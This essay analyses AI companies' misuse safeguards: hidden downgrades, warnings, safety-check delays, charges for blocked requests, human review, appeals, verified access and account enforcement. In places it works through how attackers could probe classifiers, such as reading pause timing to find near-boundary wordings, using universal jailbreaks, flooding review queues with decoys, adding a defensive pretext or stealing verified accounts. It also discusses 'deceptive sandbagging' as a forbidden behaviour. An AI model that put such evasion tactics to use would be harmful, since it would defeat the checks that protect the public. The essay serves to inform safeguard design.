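A company can also widen a hidden safeguard without anyone outside noticing. Users might see answers get worse, but they couldn't tell a wider filter from an ordinary fault. Fable 5's users already had some reason for suspicion, because developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse. A company could answer this objection by publishing how often the safeguard acts and letting an independent auditor check the figures. Anthropic published an estimate, but many critics didn't believe it.

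### How secrecy affects people who were never flagged

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that a visible downgrade shows attackers what triggers the classifier and forces the company to flag more requests. He still thought secrecy was worse, because far more people would worry about hidden limits than would ever encounter one. He would rather have ten times as many visible fallbacks.

By his figures, a little worry is enough to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's estimate gives 300 hidden limits per million requests, and ten times as many visible fallbacks would be 3,000. Mowshowitz imagined users worrying about 3% of requests, or 30,000. Suppose all the flagged users are honest and a hidden limit does no more harm than a visible fallback, an assumption that favors secrecy. Secrecy then avoids the equivalent of 2,700 fallbacks but causes 30,000 cases of worry, so it is the better choice only if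 each case of worry does less than 9% as much harm as a fallback (2,700 ÷ 30,000).

A moment's doubt probably falls below that threshold, but repeating the work with another model to check it would easily exceed it. The 3% is Mowshowitz's illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how many users were worried or what they did about it. If only 0.3% of requests caused worry, secrecy would be better unless each case of worry did about 90% as much harm as a fallback.

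Mowshowitz also replied to the critics, arguing that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training the models to avoid sexual or violent material. So the objection can't be to invisible limits as such. But inhibitions from training are part of the model that everyone uses, and outsiders can study them by sending the model test questions. A limit that depends on a classifier can be inactive during such a test but still apply when a particular customer needs help.

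### Telling users about the limit but not the reason

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how it wants its models to behave, suggests a compromise. According to a passage quoted in *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about not helping fully. The passage rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best the model can do.

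The hidden limits would have misled the user whether or not they broke this rule. One could argue that they didn't, because the company weakened the model from outside and the model may still have given the best answers it could.

Under the compromise, the weather engineer would see a notice that the answer was limited, without learning which classifier had fired or what had triggered it. The notice would remove most of the danger of relying on bad code, but the engineer would have more trouble rephrasing the request and might not know which mistake to report.

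Telling users that an answer was limited, but not why, would do little to stop probing, because attackers could still learn from the notice which requests had failed. Keeping the reason secret might slow an attacker who faces several classifiers and doesn't know which one to evade. A company that adopts this compromise would therefore probably need nearly as wide a margin as if it gave a full explanation.

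The company could instead publish a precise list of the affected topics and not tell users when an individual answer is limited. Attackers would learn less, and careful users could take those topics elsewhere. Anthropic's original policy resembled this, except that the list was vague and most users would never have found it in the system card. Even a clear list wouldn't have helped the weather engineer, who had no reason to think that a forecasting model counted as a frontier language model.

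As another compromise, the company could send its notices a day late. An attacker who had to learn from each round of attempts before planning the next would then need 20 days for 20 rounds. Delayed bans withhold feedback in a similar way. The engineer would still find out long before the training run failed, though perhaps after sharing the code with colleagues. A late notice would not help someone who needed to act on the answer at once, such as a security team in the middle of an attack.

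A company could also give immediate notices only to users it has verified. The essay on silent safeguards reprints an answer in which Fable 5 proposes this, along with firm limits on scope and independent audits. The model had read press coverage of the dispute, so its opinion is hardly independent, but the idea has some merit. The institute could verify itself and see every flag, while an anonymous account would see none. Unverified honest users would still receive worse answers without knowing it, and an attacker with a verified account could use its notices to map the boundary for everyone else.

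## Warnings, waiting time and charges

Friction is a burden that a company places on a flagged request without refusing it. A user who accepts the burden, and whose request then passes, still gets a full answer from the model they chose, so a successful attempt is just as useful to them. Friction can only make people less willing to try, or make each attempt slower or more expensive.

| Form of friction | What the user meets | How it might deter misuse |
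|---|---|---|
| Warning that informs | A notice that the topic is sensitive or that a check is running | The user thinks again |
| Warning that threatens | A notice that further flags could lead to a penalty | The user fears the penalty |
| Wait | A slower answer while another check runs | Fewer attempts fit into an hour |
| Charge | A bill for a request that got no answer | Each attempt costs more |

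It isn't always clear whether a warning is information or a threat. Some versions of OpenAI's apps told users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The notice mentioned no penalty, but many people would read it as a threat. OpenAI says the notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. Its warnings to developers are more explicit. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organization's access to the model, usually after seven days.

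### Do warnings change what people do?

The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on Twitter. When software judged that a user was about to post something offensive, users in one group saw a prompt asking them to reconsider, and users in the other saw nothing. The prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets, although users who saw the prompt sent roughly 70% of the flagged tweets unchanged. Part of the drop came from prompted users writing fewer offensive tweets afterward.

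A threat of detection seems to have a larger effect. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, wanted to know whether warnings could deter people from looking for sexual images of children. For ethical reasons, they advertised a fake site for legal pornography with adult performers who look young. They randomly assigned the 419 people who tried to visit it to see no warning or one of four warnings. Two described harm, either to viewers or to the people in the images. The others said that police could trace visitors or that the material might be illegal. About three quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those who saw a warning about the police or the law.

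These people were acting on impulse. The Twitter users were often angry, and the visitors to the fake site had clicked on an advertisement. A curious teenager who asks a chatbot about explosives may be acting on impulse too, and a warning could well end the conversation. A warning is less likely to deter someone who has spent a month planning an attack, because that person has already thought about the risks, and nobody will read it if they are using a program to try thousands of wordings.

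Both experiments also measured what people did in only one place. A visitor who left the fake site could have looked for another, and someone warned by one company's model can try a different company's. Even in the stronger result, about half of the warned visitors still tried to get in, which would be a poor outcome if the danger were a biological weapon.

The most useful thing an attacker learns from a warning may be that the classifier flagged the request. A company could hide this by showing the same warning to everyone who asks about a broad topic, whether or not their request was flagged, but honest users would soon learn to ignore it.

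### OpenAI's additional safety checks

OpenAI combined a notice with a wait on two of the three GPT-5.6 models it released in mid-2026: Sol, the most capable, and Terra, a cheaper one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the wait. Classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text while a separate check examines the answer, then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. This resembles the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, except that OpenAI's users can see when the second stage is running.

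In June, the coding tool Codex showed users the notice "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." Users didn't have to do anything. If the check found the answer safe, the answer continued. Otherwise, Codex hard-blocked it and told the user that the content couldn't be shown.

The notice also gave users the option to retry the request on Luna, a faster model that doesn't have these pauses. Luna still has a classifier that detects sensitive topics and a second model that can block dangerous answers, so switching doesn't avoid all the safeguards. OpenAI stressed that switching was optional and that this control would never change models silently. Codex users had complained earlier in the year when their work went to an older model without notice.

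The offer is in effect a fallback that the user chooses. A user can take Luna's answer at once if the question is easy, or wait if they need Sol. Anthropic's automatic fallback gives a wrongly flagged user the weaker model's answer even when the stronger model's would have been harmless. OpenAI's second check can correct the mistake, in which case the user loses only time. If the second check repeats the mistake, the user is left with a block and whatever Luna will provide.

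Two things could trigger a check: the content of the request or answer, or a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems classified as risky. In the second case, the checks could temporarily apply to every request the account sent to Sol or Terra, on any subject. A programmer who spent the morning testing a company's defenses might then have to wait for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI gave no fixed end date, because new risky activity could extend the period. Users could report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but this didn't lift the checks.

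By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also covered ChatGPT, but it was much shorter. It no longer explained what triggers a check or mentioned the account-wide extension or the offer of a faster model. The features may still have existed, since the system card had presented the retry option only three weeks earlier as a way to reduce friction for honest users. But a user whose every request had become slow could no longer learn the likely reason from that page. The shorter page also gave attackers less information, although OpenAI did not say whether this was why it made the change.

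OpenAI has kept using delays since then. In November 2026, its developer guide still described a delayed answer as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention", and OpenAI suggested that developers show a loading symbol during the delay. The company also strengthened its cybersecurity protections for GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it released in September. Zahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Astra* that the new safeguards could stop a ChatGPT task partway through.

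### What a wait costs each side

OpenAI has not said how long a typical check takes. Suppose it takes 30 seconds. An honest user who is mistakenly flagged twice a day would lose a minute, which most people would prefer to a refusal. The earlier hypothetical attacker, who needs 2,000 flagged attempts, would wait about 17 hours if each attempt had to finish before the next began. With 20 accounts working at once, the wait would be about 50 minutes. A delay therefore slows automated probing only if the company also limits how many requests people can send at once.

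Account-wide checks can be much harder on an honest professional. If every check took the full 30 seconds, someone who sends 200 requests a day would lose 100 minutes a day, or about 17 hours over ten working days. That is as long as the attacker's entire search, which can run overnight without the attacker having to sit through the delays as the professional does.

OpenAI's case for friction depends on attackers needing many answers. For biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several steps, so frequent refusals or bans would be a serious obstacle. For cyberattacks, it expects a project to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort would add up quickly. Waiting time could add up in the same way, so even a minor delay may become a major obstacle when repeated 300 times.

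A universal jailbreak weakens this argument, because one technique then works for the whole project. If that technique keeps the first classifier from firing, the attacker never has to wait. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers wouldn't have, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live information about which classifiers had fired. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

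The pause may also give attackers a cruder version of the live information the testers had. With a visible check, an attacker can sort wordings into three groups instead of two: those that ran without a pause, those that passed after one, and those the system blocked. A wording in the middle group is probably close to the boundary, which makes it a good starting point for the next attempt. Hiding the notice wouldn't help much, because a program can measure the delay.

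Account-wide checks remove most of this signal. Because every request is paused, the attacker still learns the final result but can no longer use the pauses to tell which successful wordings nearly failed. This advantage has to be weighed against the time honest professionals lose to the checks.

### Charging for blocked requests

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. Those requests also didn't count toward the customer's rate limit (the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time). These rules had changed by the autumn.

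| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked before any output: biology, distillation, frontier AI development | Free | Charged at normal rates |
| Blocked before any output: cybersecurity and other topics | Free | Free |
| Blocked partway through an answer | Charged for the input and the text already sent | Charged for the input and the text already sent |
| Do requests blocked before any output count toward the rate limit? | No | Yes |

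The June rules were generous to honest users, but they made flagged attempts cheaper for attackers than successful ones. Debenedetti and colleagues had argued instead for an extra cost for every flag. If the classifier had fired before any output, the 2,000 flagged attempts in the hypothetical search would have been free under the June rules instead of costing $40, and the rate limit wouldn't have slowed them.

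Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the change is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The word "coordinated" matters because $40 would deter hardly anyone, whereas an automated search needing 500,000 flagged attempts would cost $10,000 at the same price per attempt. Distillation also requires huge numbers of requests, so a charge on each failure could become expensive. Counting blocked requests toward the rate limit may matter just as much. At 50 requests a minute, 500,000 attempts would take one account about a week.

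### Why Anthropic charges for only some topics

A charge falls on wrongly flagged users as well as attackers, so Anthropic charges only in the categories where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It does not charge in cybersecurity, because ordinary programming often touches on security and Anthropic would bill many programmers for its own errors. It would also earn money from those errors, which would give customers a reason to doubt its efforts to reduce them. Anthropic says the list of charged categories may change as it measures and refines its classifiers.

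Even with a low false positive rate, honest users can pay most of the charges. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier with a 0.05% false positive rate raised about 500 false flags and 95 correct ones. At $0.02 per flag, honest users would pay about $10 in total and attackers about $1.90. If a large attack made 10,000 of the million requests harmful, the same classifier would flag about 9,500 of them, and attackers would pay about 95% of the total. The charge is therefore suited to large attacks, and at other times it costs honest users little as a group.

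Charging for blocked requests may cost some customers more than others. The help page refers to low false positive *rates*, while Anthropic's developer guide refers to low *volumes* of false positives. Volume can be low because few customers work on a topic, even if the classifier flags a large share of what those customers send. Under Anthropic's scope-based definition of a false positive, the company could also bill a virologist for a blocked harmless question without regarding the block as a mistake.

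With fallback turned on, that virologist pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. Anthropic gives a credit for most models, but it covers only the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model. At launch, Bricken and colleagues told developers that in most cases a fallback from Fable 5 would not add to their costs.

Anthropic's charge also rises with the length of the request. This tends to favor attackers, who can keep their probes short, over honest users, who often have long conversations full of files and earlier work. If a 2,000-token probe costs $0.02, a block in a 200,000-token conversation costs $2 at the same rate. Discounts for recently processed text would narrow the gap.

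For one of its developer interfaces, SpaceXAI's *Pricing* page lists a flat fee of $0.05 for each request that the company's system catches before the model starts to write. Input to its Grok 4.7 model normally costs $2 per million tokens, so the fee is 25 times the input price of a 1,000-token probe ($0.002) but only a quarter of the input price of a 100,000-token request ($0.20). Relative to the normal price, the fee is therefore highest for short probes. SpaceXAI lists no exemption for topics where its classifier often makes mistakes, so it could be charging many honest users whom Anthropic's rule would spare.

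Both charges are far smaller than the cost of losing accounts. The 2,000 attempts in the hypothetical search would cost $100 under SpaceXAI's fee, compared with about $3,000 if the company closed accounts after 20 flags. A fee of $1.50 per flag would match that, but an honest user with 20 mistaken flags would then owe $30.

### Advice to rephrase

Both companies tell users to edit a blocked request and try again. OpenAI's more detailed advice, which attackers can also read, is to narrow the request, focus on a defensive purpose, and leave out details of exploits or laboratory procedures that the purpose doesn't require.

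Suppose a hospital engineer has fixed a flaw in the patient records system and asks an AI system for a working exploit to test the fix, but the AI system blocks the answer. The engineer could instead ask how to confirm that the fix is in place and which signs of an attack to look for in the logs. That answer is safer and may be all the engineer needs. An attacker who asked the same question would gain little from the answer.

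The engineer could also keep asking for the exploit and add that it is for defending a hospital. If that works, an attacker can add the same sentence. OpenAI warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. That is true of its policy but may not be true of its classifiers, which could be as sensitive to wording as the models that Uppaal and colleagues tested. Advice to rephrase is therefore safest when it leads users to ask for something less dangerous, and when the classifier's decision depends more on the answer than on the stated purpose.

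An engineer who needs the exploit itself to check that a repair stops a real attack can't solve the problem by rewording the request, and needs a way to show who they are.

Friction can also penalize people for following the advice to reword a request. Under the rules OpenAI described in June, a failed second attempt might count as new risky activity and prolong the account-wide checks. Under Anthropic's current rules, a biologist who edits a blocked question and is blocked again is charged for both attempts. A company could avoid much of this by ignoring the first few failed rewordings. The allowance would have to apply to the account, because an attacker could otherwise get a new one with every request. If each account were allowed three failures a day without penalty, the engineer would rarely notice the limit, while the attacker who needs 2,000 flagged attempts would need 100 accounts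 for about a week to avoid the penalties.

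## Human review, appeals and verified access

When a hospital engineer asks for a working exploit, a person at the company could decide whether to send it, or could review the flag after the answer goes out and decide what to do about the account. The company could also verify the engineer's identity and job in advance, so that it doesn't have to make the same decision for every request.

A chat user expects an answer within seconds, but a decision about an account can take days, and vetting a security team can take weeks.

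### Reviewing an answer before the user sees it

Live chat services rarely hold a flagged answer until a person approves it, mainly because human review is slow. In the earlier hypothetical case, a classifier raised about 5,095 flags in a million requests. If those requests are one day's traffic, a flag arrives every 17 seconds. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each flag can handle 15 an hour, so keeping up takes about 14 reviewers working around the clock.

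Flags also don't arrive evenly. If they came in at twice the usual rate for an hour, more than 200 answers would be waiting by the end, and the last user in line would wait about another hour.

A reviewer often has little more information than the classifier did. An engineer's request for an exploit may read exactly like an attacker's, and a reviewer can't tell from reading it for four minutes whether the sender works for a hospital.

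Review before release works better when nobody expects an instant answer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page on the company's scheme for security professionals, describes a "managed service" in which a security firm's staff use Claude to do work for a client. The client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. The reviewer knows the client and the contract, and an extra hour matters little for a report that takes a week to prepare. Review before release should also suit requests submitted in large batches and AI agents that work for hours. With an agent, a person could check one risky step while the rest of the task continues.

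### How many reviewers a company would need

Reviewing flags afterward removes the time pressure but doesn't reduce the workload. At four minutes each, 5,095 flags take about 340 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. A company with a hundred times the traffic and the same flag rate would need more than 4,000 people.

Those reviewers would spend nearly all their time on people who had done nothing wrong. Only 95 of the flags are correct, so a reviewer who checked 120 in a shift would see about two harmful requests. The people in the other 118 conversations might not want a stranger to read what they wrote.

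Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. They would then confirm about 86 correct flags and 250 mistaken ones, so about three quarters of the users they judged dangerous would be innocent. That is much better than the classifier alone, whose flags were wrong 98% of the time, but it is a poor basis for closing an account without an appeal.

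### Putting the most suspicious flags first

A company can avoid most of this work by ranking its flags by how suspicious they are and reviewing only the top ones. The top 5% is about 255 flags, which take 17 hours to review, enough work for roughly two people.

The company's gain depends on the quality of the ranking. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 5% would contain about five of the 95 harmful requests. If it put half of them there, reviewers would find about 47, or nearly one in every five flags they read instead of one in 54.

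The other 48 harmful requests would be among 4,840 flags that nobody reads. They would probably include the ones that a skilled attacker had disguised, while a curious teenager's crude question about bombs would go to the top. The company still needs an automatic response for everything below the cutoff, such as a partial answer or a fallback.

If reviewers also read a small random sample of the unread flags, the company would see what it was missing. Reading 50 more flags a day would take them a little over three hours, and they would find one of those harmful requests about every two days. That is too few to stop many attackers, but over several months it would show whether the ranking was getting worse.

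An attacker could also try to hide a real case by flooding the review queue with decoys. If reviewers can read 255 flags a day, 2,000 alarming but meaningless requests would occupy them for nearly eight days and, at the earlier price of $0.02 each, cost the attacker $40.

Flooding the review queue becomes much more expensive if reviewers judge accounts instead of single requests, because 2,000 flags from one account then make one case. To fill one day's queue, the attacker would need about 255 accounts, or $7,650 at the earlier price of $30 each, and would lose those accounts as reviewers closed them. The company could reduce the load further by grouping near-identical requests from different accounts into one case.

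### Who reads flagged conversations

Reviewers can read a conversation only if the company has kept it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets a 30-day retention period for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and mainly affected businesses that had used Claude under "zero data retention", under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers.

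By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change or suppress. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A mistaken flag can therefore expose an honest user's conversation to a reviewer and keep it stored beyond 30 days.

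Anthropic says it needs the data to detect attacks that show up only across many requests.

Many businesses objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their internal use. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement for eligible organizations, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search it for signs of misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't require review by its own employees. This restores the customer's privacy, but the customer has to provide the staff to review flags.

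OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A customer that wants to appeal or explain can choose to share the conversation.

A bank's reviewers can find out whether a penetration test had permission, while an AI company's staff could only guess. They also have good reason to look for stolen passwords, which Anthropic says were involved in some of the misuse it has seen. But if the customer is the attacker, it receives the flags about its own conduct. OpenAI has some protection against this because it can act on a flag's category and severity without reading the text. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what it would do about a customer that ignored its flags, so preventing such misuse depends heavily on which organizations it accepts.

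### How appeals work

A user can dispute a single block or the loss of an account. For a single block, most of Anthropic's users can only send feedback, which may improve the classifier but comes too late to help with the blocked task. Members of the Cyber Verification Program can report the block through a form, and Anthropic's team will review it, according to an email the company sent to a newly approved member (Anthropic, 2026).

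To appeal, someone who has lost an account has to log in to it and fill out a form. Anthropic's safeguards team can then review the case again. Attackers can appeal too, but few would want to explain themselves to an investigator for each of the 100 accounts in the earlier example.

Anthropic publishes the number of appeals and how many succeed. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) has the latest figures, and *Platform Security* (Anthropic, 2025) has the oldest. No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of people who have lost accounts, repeats the company's numbers for the second half of 2025.

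| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of successful appeals more than tripled. These figures could mean either that Anthropic had begun banning people on weaker evidence or that its reviewers had become more willing to admit mistakes.

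These figures also can't show how often the safety classifiers are wrong, because they include every kind of ban, such as bans for using Claude from an unsupported country. In each period, only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest had appealed and succeeded equally often, Anthropic would have reversed about 1.2 million bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000. The number of mistaken bans is probably well below 1.2 million, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But it could easily be several times 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have switched to another company instead of appealing.

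No company seems to publish how often its reviewers reverse individual flags, which would be the more useful number for judging a classifier.

Appeals need staff as well. The 398,000 appeals work out to about 2,200 a day. At four minutes per appeal, they would keep 18 people busy, and reviewing a disputed ban fairly probably takes much longer.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Reviewers also need a rule for what to do after they reach a conclusion. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

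OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to the German broadcaster DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

The automated system had flagged the account, and people had reviewed it eight months before the shooting. Their rule for calling the police was the weak point because it required signs of an imminent plan, and someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target or date.

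OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that experts in mental health and behavior help assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would report the account if the company found it today. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, which suggests the work started before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI banned under the old rule.

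The ban was less effective than it seemed because the teenager had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds, and a direct line to the Canadian police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He has also called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user, which would take that decision away from individual companies.

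A looser rule also does harm. The website Seek Your Sounds reports OpenAI's view that unannounced police visits can distress people and invade their privacy. If only one in every 1,000 people OpenAI reported would have gone on to attack, the police would visit 999 others, some of whom might have been using ChatGPT to talk through a crisis. Nobody can know whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

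A rule can also rest on facts that reviewers can establish. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic acted because the users had hidden what they were doing. Tom's Guide adds that one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Reviewers can check a user's location much more easily than their intentions. But an honest virologist in an unsupported country, with no permitted way to use Claude, might hide in much the same way.

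### Checking users in advance

Reviewing flags one at a time wastes reviewers' time when a professional triggers the classifier all day. Ten mistaken flags a day from one person would take a reviewer 40 minutes. If checking that person's identity and work took two hours, it would save that much review time in three days.

Giving such users verified access, with lighter safeguards, also makes flags on other users more likely to be correct. Suppose half of the 5,000 false flags in the invented example come from professionals, and verification removes them all. The review queue would shrink from about 340 hours to 173, and the share of correct flags would double, to nearly 4%.

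OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the program as relief for honest users whose dual-use requests its safeguards had obstructed. By May the program had two levels above ordinary access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the levels respond to requests about a publicly known flaw:

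| Access | Request for an exploit to test a repair | Request to run it against a live website |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | A block, or a partial answer without the exploit | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | The exploit and a vulnerable test server | Defensive help only |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | The model carries out the test |

The hospital engineer would need only the middle level. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for specialists such as penetration testers, and OpenAI combines it with stronger verification and closer monitoring.

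Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
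| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive security work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, stay off limits in every tier.

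Approval can be quick. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked its writer's work one morning and Anthropic approved the writer for an earlier version of the program three hours later. The writer thought Anthropic favored people with public work and ties to a specific organization. That was one person's impression, but it is consistent with the evidence Anthropic now requests from applicants for Red Team Access.

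Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organizations access to its most capable models for their own research. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to members of its cybersecurity program.

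### Who gets left out

A freelance penetration tester with ten years' experience can't get Red Team Access, because Anthropic doesn't offer it to individuals. Defense Access is open to the freelancer, but it doesn't cover penetration testing. By default, it also covers only the member's own work, so a freelancer has to apply separately to use it for clients.

Some organizations may not qualify either. A version of the program page from earlier in October gave reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organization:

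- Its main business isn't defense against cyberattacks.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- It operates where somebody could divert the technology or compel the organization to hand over access.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which makes Anthropic more cautious.

These reasons make sense as protection against misuse, but they can exclude honest people for circumstances they can't change. A security team at a hospital in a country with an intrusive government may need the help more than a bank in New York does. In biology, a student or researcher without an institution can't use either company's program.

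Verified access favors people who already have credentials and employers. The people it leaves out still need a good partial answer or fallback. A company that offers verification as its remedy for false positives should count how many of the users it blocks could join the program.

Even members still meet some mistaken blocks. Anthropic warns them that its classifiers may stop work that their tier allows.

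### What a verified account is worth to an attacker

Lighter safeguards make an account more valuable to steal. In August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak, its expanded cybersecurity program, into two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cybersecurity safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers models trained to refuse less. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports how often the models at each level completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, in OpenAI's own test.

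| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the safeguards around Sol made almost no difference on this test, presumably because Sol itself is trained to refuse. A thief with a Blue account would gain little on these tasks, though the test doesn't measure the more ordinary security work that Blue is meant to allow. A thief with a Red account would get an answer to nearly every request.

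In the earlier example, searching for a way past the filter cost about $3,000 when the company closed accounts after 20 flags. A stolen account with the right permissions gives the same help without the search, so an attacker might pay up to $3,000 for it, which is 100 times the price of an ordinary account.

Both companies therefore require unusually strong account security from members. OpenAI has required a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login, for every individual Daybreak account since September 1. Anthropic requires Red Team members to use a login method that a fake website can't capture, work on devices their organization controls, and pass background checks. For Defense Access, it has limited API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, to seven days, which restricts how long a thief can use a stolen key. Anthropic planned to stop accepting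 these keys on December 15.

None of this stops a member from misusing their own account. OpenAI says wider access depends on greater confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. An identity check confirms only who the user is. A tester with permission to attack one client's network could use the same account to attack another's without permission, and the request might look the same.

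*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that companies whose AI models could help someone design a pathogen verify their users and then monitor their requests for suspicious activity, as banks do with customers and their transactions. Monitoring is easier when a company knows who its users are, because it can link all of a user's requests and ask about the ones it doesn't understand.

Anthropic already combines verified access with human review in its cybersecurity program. Members get fewer blocks, but by default they must let the company store their data and have people review their flags. Organizations exempt from data retention can join without this storage if they use the program only for internal work. If one of these organizations turns out to be untrustworthy, Anthropic has fewer records to check.

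## Acting later and acting on accounts

Under delayed enforcement, a company records a flag but lets the answer through and responds later. This helps honest users, because the company has time to catch a mistaken flag before they lose anything, but it also helps attackers, who already have the answer by the time the company responds.

How soon a company acts is a separate choice from whether it acts on an account or a single answer. It can lock an account within a second of a flag, or withdraw one answer an hour later and leave the account alone. The two choices are easy to confuse because bans usually come late.

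| When the company acts | On the request | On the account | On the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the answer | Stops the answer partway | Locks the account at its twentieth flag | Shuts off access in the middle of a task |
| Minutes or hours later | Removes the answer from the screen | Sends the user's next requests to a weaker model | Emails a warning |
| Days or weeks later | Deletes the answer from the saved conversation | Suspends or bans the user | Ends the contract |

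### Filters that run beside an answer

The shortest delays last a second or two. An ordinary filter slows a streamed answer down by checking each piece of text before releasing it. An asynchronous filter checks the text while the system is already sending it.

Microsoft offered an asynchronous filter to business customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. At launch, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the filter might let through some harmful text that the ordinary filter would have stopped at once. Microsoft first limited the option to approved customers with uses such as search, summaries and writing code, but has since opened it to all customers. Microsoft says the filter's warning can now lag behind the text by up to about 1,000 characters.

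A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, which is more than enough to state the one setting that makes a dangerous process work. By the time the warning arrives, the customer's program has already received the text. Only that program can remove it from the screen, and an attacker's program would keep it.

Asynchronous filtering suits text that harms by upsetting or misleading the reader, such as an insult from a shop's chatbot, because the shop wants the insult gone and will remove it. The filter offers little protection when the recipient wants to misuse the text.

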